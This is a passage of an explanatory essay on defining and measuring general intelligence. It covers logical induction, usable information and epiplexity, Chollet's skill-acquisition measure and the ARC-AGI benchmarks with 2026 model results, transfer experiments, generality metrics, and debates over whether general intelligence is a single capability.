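The paper includes an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one giant trader, and every day it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because every trader's orders must vary smoothly with the prices. Otherwise, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" could have no stable price. Traders would rush to buy it below 50 cents, because it would be true, and rush to sell it at 50 cents or above, because it would be false.

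The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. The criterion allows prices to be nonsense for the first million days, and there is no computable rule for how long to wait before the price of a provable statement gets close to $1. A reasoner with limited time must also choose which statements to consider, and the algorithm does not do this. Bounded optimality at least defines a best program for a particular machine, which this criterion does not. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have coherent probabilities for calculations it has not done, but not that it can get them with little computation.

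### Information that an observer can use

Claude Shannon's information theory also ignores the cost of calculation. By its standard, a set of intercepted messages in code can contain a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An eavesdropper without the key learns almost nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore count only the information that a particular observer can use:

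$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

V is the set of prediction rules available to the observer. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the observer's average surprise at Y, in bits, when using the best of those rules without seeing X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the average surprise after seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is Shannon's mutual information.

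Suppose a hall lamp has two switches and is on only when their positions differ, and somebody sets each switch at random. Together, the two positions determine whether the lamp is on, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But an observer whose rules can use only one switch's position gets 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever way that switch points. If a friend replaces the two positions with a note that reads "same" or "different", the observer can use the whole bit.

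In Shannon's theory, no calculation can increase the information that data contain about something else. But calculation can increase usable information, as it does when the friend writes the note or a codebreaker decrypts a message. A good abstraction is valuable because it puts some of the information in the details into a form that a limited mind can use, though it adds none. Encryption, as in the mind that Wentworth imagined, makes information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about learned representations, which can contain a fact in a form too complicated for a later model to extract.

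Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what will always look like noise. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprise that remains when the observer uses it. A longer program wins only if it removes more surprise than it adds length. The length of the winning program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure in the data that this observer can learn. The remaining surprise is the part that looks random.

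Cryptographers use short programs that expand a small random seed into a long string of bits. If the program is secure, no fast test can distinguish its output from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and so have a very short description of the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a fast observer, nearly every bit is noise and the epiplexity is close to zero.

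They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 places along, and the models learned this quickly. Rule 30 takes only a few more words to state, but the models made no progress on it. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

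All three automata follow equally exact rules, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The models failed on rule 30 partly because of their own limits, since an ordinary program on a laptop can easily compute the exact answer with 3,072 cell updates, one for each cell at each step.

An observer with limited computation may need a longer program than the one that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules for cells on a grid produce shapes that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computation can apply the rules cell by cell and ignore the shapes, but one with less has to learn the kinds of shape and how each behaves, which are not part of the rules. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn and does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular new task.

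### Where no summary helps

A secure hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Computing the string is quick, but the only known way to find a file that produces a given string is to try one file after another, which takes about 2<sup>256</sup> tries on average for a 256-bit string.

Intermediate goals would shorten the search, just as a burglar could open a safe faster if it clicked whenever a dial reached the right position. But cryptographers design hash functions so that a nearly correct guess gives no sign of being close. A planner therefore can't find intermediate goals by viewing the problem more abstractly.

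A hash function is useful as a black box for computing hashes. An office manager can check that a customs form arrived unaltered by comparing its hash with the original's, without knowing how the function works. General intelligence does not help with the harder task of recovering a file from its hash. A program that already stores the original file can reverse that one hash instantly, and would do better at this task than a mind that could learn any trade.

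These limits are conjectures, and some similar ones have recently weakened. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The attack reduces the work needed to break one version from an intended 2<sup>128</sup> steps to at most 2<sup>108</sup>, about a millionth as much but still impractical, according to the cryptographer Aumasson in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). The other improves an attack on a weakened form of the cipher AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

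A later result from Anthropic concerns two standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the new attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that three companion papers support the security of this type of encryption.

The attack on HAWK exploits structure that its designers had not allowed for. None of these attacks is on a hash function, but nobody has proved that any hash function is free of such structure.

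## Measuring transfer to new problems

In every test of general intelligence, a system may pass by building a new abstraction during the test or by using one that its training or designers had already supplied, and a correct answer alone does not show which it did. For example, a program could immediately recover a file from its hash because it had stored the file or because it had discovered a flaw in the hash function. Someone who saw only the recovered file could not tell which.

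### Skill and practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a score means little unless we know how much training data and built-in knowledge produced it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. Deep Blue's play is not evidence of a similar ability to learn, because its engineers did most of the learning. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like.

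Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks T on which we want to judge the system. Chollet thinks people can sensibly assess only a scope of tasks that matter to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale for all minds. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is how much we value solving it. C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time loses half the credit.

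The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P stands for priors, the fraction that the system has from the start. E stands for experience, the relevant new information in each training step, summed over all steps. If a learner fails to absorb a fact and meets it again, the fact counts again.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the solution still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The test point at −0.1 is also "true", so that rule fails, while a longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. When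 the simplest rule for the training examples also works in the test, GD is zero and the task earns no credit.

Suppose three programs learn the same puzzle game, and each ends up solving 90 per cent of new levels. The first learns each lesson the first time. The second needs every lesson four times. The third learns nothing, because its designers wrote nearly the whole solution into it. If ω is 1 and each program is certain to reach this level, the formula gives:

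| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Credit for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Ready-made solution | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. A tester can only try to keep priors and experience roughly equal. The formula also leaves out computation, so a program that runs for a thousand years on three examples gets as much credit as one that runs for a minute. Because Chollet's definition limits a system's data but not its computation, a system could do very well under it and still be useless under the four-part definition, which does limit computation.

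### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to keep the priors fixed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new starting grid and has to produce the result. The rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow, or to let each loose square fall until it lands on something.

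The rules draw on what Chollet takes to be innate human knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. No puzzle requires knowing a language, or even knowing that an arrow indicates a direction. Each puzzle has its own rule and the competition puzzles are secret, so memorized answers are of little use.

Language models that answered straight away did badly on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored about 88 per cent at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for about $12 a puzzle.

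Systems have reached similar scores on this set with very different amounts of training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. It beat many language models that had trained on vast amounts of text. By Chollet's definition, its 44 per cent deserves more credit than the same score from a language model. But Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the test needs, and the network scored only 7 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

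ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two people in a test panel had solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent in the 2025 competition, where entries had to run on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition, which ended in December, with a score of 91.25 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) counts four teams above 85 per cent.

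*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system from the 2026 entries. Several copies of an openly available language model wrote programs that might express a puzzle's rule and tested them, and another stage examined the results and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) instead describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33 per cent of a public set at $0.000035 a puzzle. This program is far weaker, but anyone can see exactly which priors it had.

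### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment.

The scoring comes close to measuring experience in Chollet's sense, because every action is a chance to learn something about the game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

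Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. The scores below are on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Keeps only its own notes (%) | Keeps its reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
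| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The two columns of scores differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and it condenses conversations that get too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the second setup on GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the standard setup, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

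This is a rare case in which testers changed a system's equipment but not the model itself, and the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. Whether memory counts as equipment is debatable. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can work out. But the lower score is also relevant, because a player who can keep only notes has to decide which facts about the game will matter later, and that tests abstraction. Claude Fable 5.2 does best on this test.

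People are still much cheaper than Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at a single game. In the standard setup, Astra's most expensive run had reasoning turned off ($49,791 for 35.2 per cent), and its cheapest had the most reasoning ($26,098 for 62.7 per cent), presumably because a player who doesn't understand a game makes many pointless moves, and each one costs money.

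Astra needed less experience than people. With its reasoning retained and its reasoning effort set to the maximum, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

### Whether models find the intended rule

A player can win a level without understanding it, so several researchers have looked at how models arrive at their answers. In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and the models' written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly notices what an action does but fits it into a mistaken idea of the whole game. Some models also dropped a correct hypothesis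 or held on to a wrong one.

Astra's records from September look quite different. It invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, the positions of the controls and the order of its planned moves. In one game with several coloured mechanisms to adjust, it wrote its plan as an ordered list of which to extend or shorten and by how much. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened.

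Astra showed the behavior we would look for under the four-part definition. It described the game at a coarser level, used that description to plan, and then used its own programs as parts of a larger plan. Notes alone would be weaker evidence, since a model could write a tidy summary and choose its moves some other way, but the programs Astra ran contributed to its play. ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human players didn't even have a scratch pad.

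Zeng and colleagues built the same method into the software around the model. Their system makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99 per cent on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because the system replayed any game in which the first model scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, models that do very poorly when they choose moves directly can do very well when made to state a rule and test it.

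A model can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models and people for both the answer and the rule on a simpler relative of ARC, in which each group of puzzles tests one concept, such as "inside" or "above". With grids given as text, the best models of the time, including o3, got about as many answers right as people, but their rules relied on surface features of the grids more often than people's did. With grids given as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but many of their rules still expressed the intended concept. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in text and understated it in images.

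The strongest ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to explain by shortcuts. A shortcut that works on one level often fails on the next, and Astra finished nearly everything in fewer moves than people did. These results are good evidence that current models can build working abstractions of small, unfamiliar worlds from little experience.

The results do not show how much experience the models had beforehand. Keeping the games secret rules out memorised solutions, but not practice on thousands of similar games, which would count heavily in the denominator of Chollet's measure of intelligence. The games also have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite goal. For these reasons, ARC Prize says that a perfect score is not proof of human-level general intelligence. It is planning a fourth version of the benchmark, for early 2027, about inventing new ideas.

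The same generation of models has proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so its abilities extend well beyond coloured grids. Ordinary work seems harder for it in some respects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

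### Transfer in artificial worlds

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what is in its training data, so they can test whether it learned an abstraction that helps with a different problem or only heuristics for the original one.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested transfer using planetary orbits. Kepler could describe a planet's path, but Newton's law of gravitation explains the path and also applies to tides and cannonballs. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions until it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet at each moment. A network that had learned Newton's law, or something equivalent, should have learned this task easily.

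The network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues applied a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers to the network's predictions. Instead of Newton's law, the program found odd expressions with nested sines and cosines, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned heuristics that worked for orbits and for little else. Large language models of the time, given some of the true forces as examples, also produced forces that fitted no sensible law, although such models can state Newton's law.

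The study shows that a network can predict very well in one domain without learning an abstraction that transfers. It doesn't show that networks can't learn one. Kepler could predict a planet's orbit from its past positions without knowing the force behind it, and the network could too, so the training did little to make it learn the law.

*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, October 2026) varied the reason directly, using puzzles like small Sudokus. Every row and column of a 6 by 6 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 6, and each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule might forbid equal numbers a chess knight's move apart. Another might require each number in one column to be 3 more than the number beside it in another column, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

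They trained a small network on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles each. One version received a symbolic description of the extra rules. A second received two solved puzzles from the same world and had to infer the rules, as in ARC. A third received only the puzzle. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that each version completed without a mistake.

| What was new in the test | Puzzle only | With description | With two examples |
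|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Two rules that had never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had all occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In the last row of the table, the network had encountered links between rows and other rules about columns, but never a link between columns. A description of such a rule uses only familiar symbols, and a person who understood them would know what to do. The network did worse with the description than with no information. In six further tests with other rules, it again scored 9 to 17 points lower with the description than with no information, but 8 to 15 points higher with examples than with no information.

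Gangloff and Hůla think the network relied too heavily on the description. A network that always gets the right description never needs to work out a rule from the numbers in the grid, so it has no other way to solve the puzzle when it can't interpret the description. To test this, they hid the description in half of the training puzzles. Accuracy in the hardest case rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, higher than that of the network that saw only the puzzle, while accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules fell by only about 2 points.

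The networks had just over a million parameters, and the researchers did not test large language models, so these percentages are not evidence about Astra or Fable. But the method could be useful for larger systems. If a test had included only new puzzles and new combinations, the network with descriptions would have seemed the best at transfer. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers controlled which parts of a rule it had seen together, and nobody outside an AI company can do that with the company's models.

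### Generality without intelligence

Other measures don't take training into account. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that needs only a record of which tasks an agent can do and how difficult each task is. It splits "general intelligence" into capability, which is how much an agent can do, and generality, which is how evenly its ability covers tasks of the same difficulty. A fully general agent succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every task above it.

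Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent gets right. Then

$$\text{capability}=\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad \text{generality}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}}$$

The square root is called the spread. If an agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty level and fails every task beyond it, the two terms under the root are equal, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failures at easy tasks and successes at hard ones both increase the spread.

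Suppose a repair shop gets equal numbers of jobs at every difficulty from 0 to 10, with half watches and half radios at each level. Vera can mend any watch and no radio. Ines can mend anything up to difficulty 4 and half of the jobs between 4 and 6, but nothing harder. Each completes half of all the jobs.

| Repairer | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Vera | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

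They would have the same average score, but this measure distinguishes them without anyone having to sort the jobs into watches and radios. By this measure, an agent can also be general but not at all clever. An apprentice who could do every job up to difficulty 1 and no others would have infinite generality and a capability of 1.

The result depends on how one measures difficulty. If most people find radios harder than watches, a scale based on how often people fail would put the radios higher, and Vera would look more general. And since the measure is based only on results, an agent with a memorised solution for every job up to difficulty 5 would count as fully general, even though it would have no way to mend a camera.

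*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and proposes that we stop testing AI systems for intelligence. It separates three assumptions behind such tests and would keep only the first: that systems should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. Part of its evidence is that models with better ARC results in 2025 did not reliably do better at practical tasks or in users' ratings.

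Dhar and colleagues argue mainly from a thought experiment about three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports, and her robot learns "a representation that transfers flexibly" between them. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and his robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general athletic ability and fails, because no single description of such an ability can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. Dhar and colleagues conclude that generality doesn't depend on the other two assumptions.

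But they have stipulated how each robot turns out. The representation that serves the first robot well also closely resembles the shared ability that the last engineer was looking for. If something inside a system explains why it does well at many tasks, it is reasonable to want to identify that thing.

Their formula for generality is also a problem because it calculates how widely an agent's successes spread around their average difficulty, which differs from the 2021 measure they present it as. Vera's generality is 0.15 by this formula, and it would fall to 0.11 if she also learned to mend every radio. The 2021 formula would make her generality infinite in that case.

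A broad record of performance may well be enough for someone choosing a system for a known range of work. Dhar and colleagues also argue that such a record supports predictions, because evaluating a system on n tasks tightens the guarantee about its future errors by a factor of roughly √n. That guarantee covers only new tasks from the same source as the old ones. The orbit network would have passed any number of tests on new solar systems, but those results would not have predicted how it would do when the researchers tested it on forces.

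## Whether general intelligence is one capability

A system may do well on many tests because one ability helps with all of them, or because it has hundreds of separate skills that happen to cover the tests. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a single ability that a system either has or lacks, and that systems that have it think differently from those that lack it.

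This is a claim about how a mind works, so it doesn't require a sudden jump in what the mind can do. Ruthenis allows that a new general intelligence might have little memory to work with, or might leave most decisions to instinct. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. But the claim is hard to test if there is no sudden jump. Ruthenis concedes that a weak general intelligence would look much like a very good system without general intelligence, so the argument for a threshold rests mostly on theory.

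### The analogy with Turing-completeness

Turing-completeness shows that an important ability can be all-or-nothing. A pocket calculator can never run a chess program, while any Turing-complete machine could run one with enough time and memory. Ruthenis suggests that general intelligence has a similar threshold, with humans above it and other animals below.

A commenter on the essay said that computers reach this threshold easily and that there is no further threshold above it. Rule 110, a cellular automaton of the kind that Finzi and colleagues used, is Turing-complete even though its rule is a table of only eight entries. Machines above the threshold still differ enormously in what they achieve, because they have different amounts of memory and run different programs. If minds are similar, people, dogs and the neural networks of 1995 may all be above the threshold, in which case it cannot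 explain why only people do science.

Ruthenis answered by dividing the ability in two. A mind must be able to build a description of any environment, which requires Turing-completeness, and it needs a planner that can use any such description immediately. Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with the planner. If you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, then heard the rules and had an hour to think, you could easily beat an opponent who moved at random. Ruthenis says you would not have to learn this by playing imaginary games, because you could see from the rules that the centre is a good square. On this view, an animal tastes a new fruit and learns simultaneously what it is and whether to eat it. The animal could not plan with a concept it had never tried out.

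This is a better account of general intelligence, but it weakens the case for a sharp threshold. A short program can take the rules of any small board game as input and start planning immediately. Given the rules of tic-tac-toe, it can play through all 255,168 possible games in about a second. It passes the test without having anything most people would call general intelligence, and it would fail at chess only because chess has too many possible games. A person avoids most of this search by noticing that four of the eight winning lines in tic-tac-toe pass through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. Some ideas save more search than others, so the ability to find them comes in degrees. A planner that can in principle use any description may be able to use very few within an hour.

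Ruthenis also argued that if a simple general algorithm were enough, the symbolic AI of the last century would have succeeded. On this account, the algorithm becomes useful only when it has a complicated world model and many heuristics. The commenter thought that symbolic AI did succeed, since it produced programming languages, planning algorithms and proof assistants. If general intelligence is useless without a lot of knowledge, growth in knowledge may explain the gains that Ruthenis attributes to the algorithm.

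The essay also compares general intelligence to probability theory, whose axioms follow from a few simple requirements. A reasoner who breaks the axioms can go badly wrong, and Ruthenis infers that reality may similarly allow only one way to be generally capable. But no mind with limited computation can fully obey the axioms, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a different standard. Real reasoners approximate the axioms to different degrees and by different methods, as one would expect if general intelligence were not all-or-nothing.

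### Whether people can model anything

People can reason about a four-dimensional cube even though nobody can easily picture one. In *general intelligence is not that definite* (2025), the alignment writer kaarelh asks what shape you would get if you hung such a cube from one corner and sliced it horizontally through the middle. You can label each corner with four digits, each 0 or 1, so that the top corner is 1111 and the bottom is 0000. The six corners halfway down have two 1s each (1100, 1010 and so on), and they form an octahedron.

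This supports Ruthenis's claim that people can model objects very different from any their ancestors encountered. But the solution depends on coordinates, which mathematicians developed over centuries. Someone who had to invent coordinates first would find the puzzle much harder.

The commenter asked Ruthenis what the world would look like if no universal ability existed. Ruthenis said that animals would sometimes succeed by methods people were fundamentally unable to understand. For example, an octopus might regularly perform a series of actions that helped it, and no biologist could ever work out why. But people seem able to explain what animals do. The commenter replied that animals and the universe were incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand them by accumulating knowledge, tools and concepts. Biologists would eventually understand the octopus on either theory, so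 the example does little to show which is right.

### Culture as the explanation

The commenter proposed instead that many animals plan, remember and form abstractions, and that humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned. Ruthenis replied that language and culture require general intelligence, since communicating new abstractions to a mind that can't plan with them is pointless.

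A simple calculation shows how culture could produce a large difference between species without a large difference between their brains. Suppose each generation retains a share r of the ideas it inherits and adds 10 of its own. The number of ideas eventually settles at

$$\frac{10}{1-r}$$

If half the ideas survive each time, the total is 20. If 90 per cent survive, it is 100, and if 99 per cent survive, it is 1,000. Raising the survival rate by a tenth, from 90 to 99 per cent, therefore makes the stock of ideas ten times larger. Ruthenis is surely right that culture depends on something about human brains, because chimpanzees that grow up among people do not become engineers. But the difference could be a modest improvement in abilities that chimpanzees already have.

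These explanations lead to different predictions about language models, which learn much of human culture from human writing. If culture accounts for most human success, an ordinary learning algorithm might be enough to make a model broadly capable and, eventually, able to add ideas of its own. If people rely on a special algorithm that the models lack, the models should know a lot but discover nothing important.

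### Specialists and the no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics doubt that even people are generally intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Programs that are not especially hard to write play much better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They think people adapt well to the kinds of tasks that mattered in human evolution, and feel generally intelligent because they cannot see their blind spots.

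Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is also a good answer to Ruthenis's argument from universality. The chess example is less persuasive, because people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Their ability to build machines that play better than they do shows the kind of generality that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind when they compared humans with falcons.

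Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" results, as Majumdar does. The version for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states that for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2)$$

The sum covers every possible task f, and d is the series of results that a method gets in its first m different attempts. Across all tasks, any given series of results is equally common for both methods, so neither can do better on average. The same holds for learning. If you have seen 1, 1, 1 and have to guess whether the next number is 1 or 0, it is 1 in as many possible tasks as it is 0.

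The reply to Majumdar applies here too, because hardly any of these tasks have a pattern. Suppose a task assigns yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 combinations, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible tasks. Fewer than 2<sup>101</sup> of them, or under one in 2<sup>923</sup>, have a rule that fits into a program of 100 bits or less. Neither people nor any other learner would do well at learning the rest from a few examples. The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is better than others on average over all conceivable tasks, but not one that is better at a wide range of tasks with patterns.

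Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. This assumes that every task needs its own share. Alice, who memorises her routes, would have to learn 190 of them to drive between any two of 20 places, but Beth can use one map for them all. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn anything important that people do, along with useful things people can't. This would require a lot of knowledge that, like Beth's map, applies to many tasks, and many people would call such a system general.

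In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong similarly finds the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in every environment. He wonders whether generalists might always be far worse than specialists that cost the same to build. His example is an AI with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each rated from 0 to 100, whose power is the product of the three ratings.

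| Abilities (social, spatial, scientific) | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

If all three AIs took equal effort to build, the specialist would be the best choice, even though multiplying the ratings rewards balance. Combining specialists might not help. Armstrong supposes that a social specialist and a spatial specialist in the same brain would interfere with each other, so the combination could have ratings of 21, 21 and 5. Its power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone.

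Armstrong's numbers were illustrative, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. One commenter objected that people can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never produced a species that specialised in either. Armstrong thought this might show only that a little understanding and planning goes a long way. Another commenter suggested that the general part of a mind might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not intelligent by itself but produces specialists.

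Someone still has to coordinate the specialists. A further comment gives the example of an expedition like Columbus's, whose leader has to divide his time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. An expert on ships can't tell him how much time to spend at court. The office manager in Leeds solved a similar problem by treating each specialist as a black box, which also kept the specialists from interfering with one another, as Parnas's interfaces do for modules. Black-box reasoning may therefore be a large part of why a generalist is worth building.

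### A growing stock of tools

kaarelh doubts that there is a single coordinating algorithm to find. Asked to explain thinking in eleven words, kaarelh would say that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". The components include words, mathematical concepts, the scientific method and habits such as asking what a problem resembles. Humans have collected a huge number of them and keep inventing more, so there is no natural place to draw a line between minds that have enough components and minds that don't.

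Ruthenis could agree about the components and say that general intelligence is the ability to find new ones. In the exchange under the essay, Ruthenis described it as an algorithm for systematically deriving the improvements that the commenter attributed to accumulated knowledge. kaarelh considers this argument and rejects it because finding components is itself a skill with many components. A mathematician looking for the flaw in a failed proof thinks in much the same way as one looking for a better definition, and both use concepts that earlier mathematicians invented.

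kaarelh also argues that a system with a fixed, fully understood method of thinking would not get far in mathematics. It might go through all possible proofs in order, but it would need more computation than could fit in the galaxy to reach anything interesting. A system that did better would have to keep reorganising its own thinking, and then someone who understood only its original design would not understand how it worked. In the same way, a person could know a universe's starting state and physical laws without understanding the animals that later evolved in it. kaarelh admits to being unsure whether this rules out every well-understood system that could prove a hard theorem.

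This argument fits the four-part definition fairly well, since building and using abstractions can be an activity with many methods and no core. It counts more heavily against the hope of finding a single mechanism in a network that is its general intelligence. kaarelh does accept the point at which an artificial system becomes smarter than humanity as one natural threshold worth worrying about.

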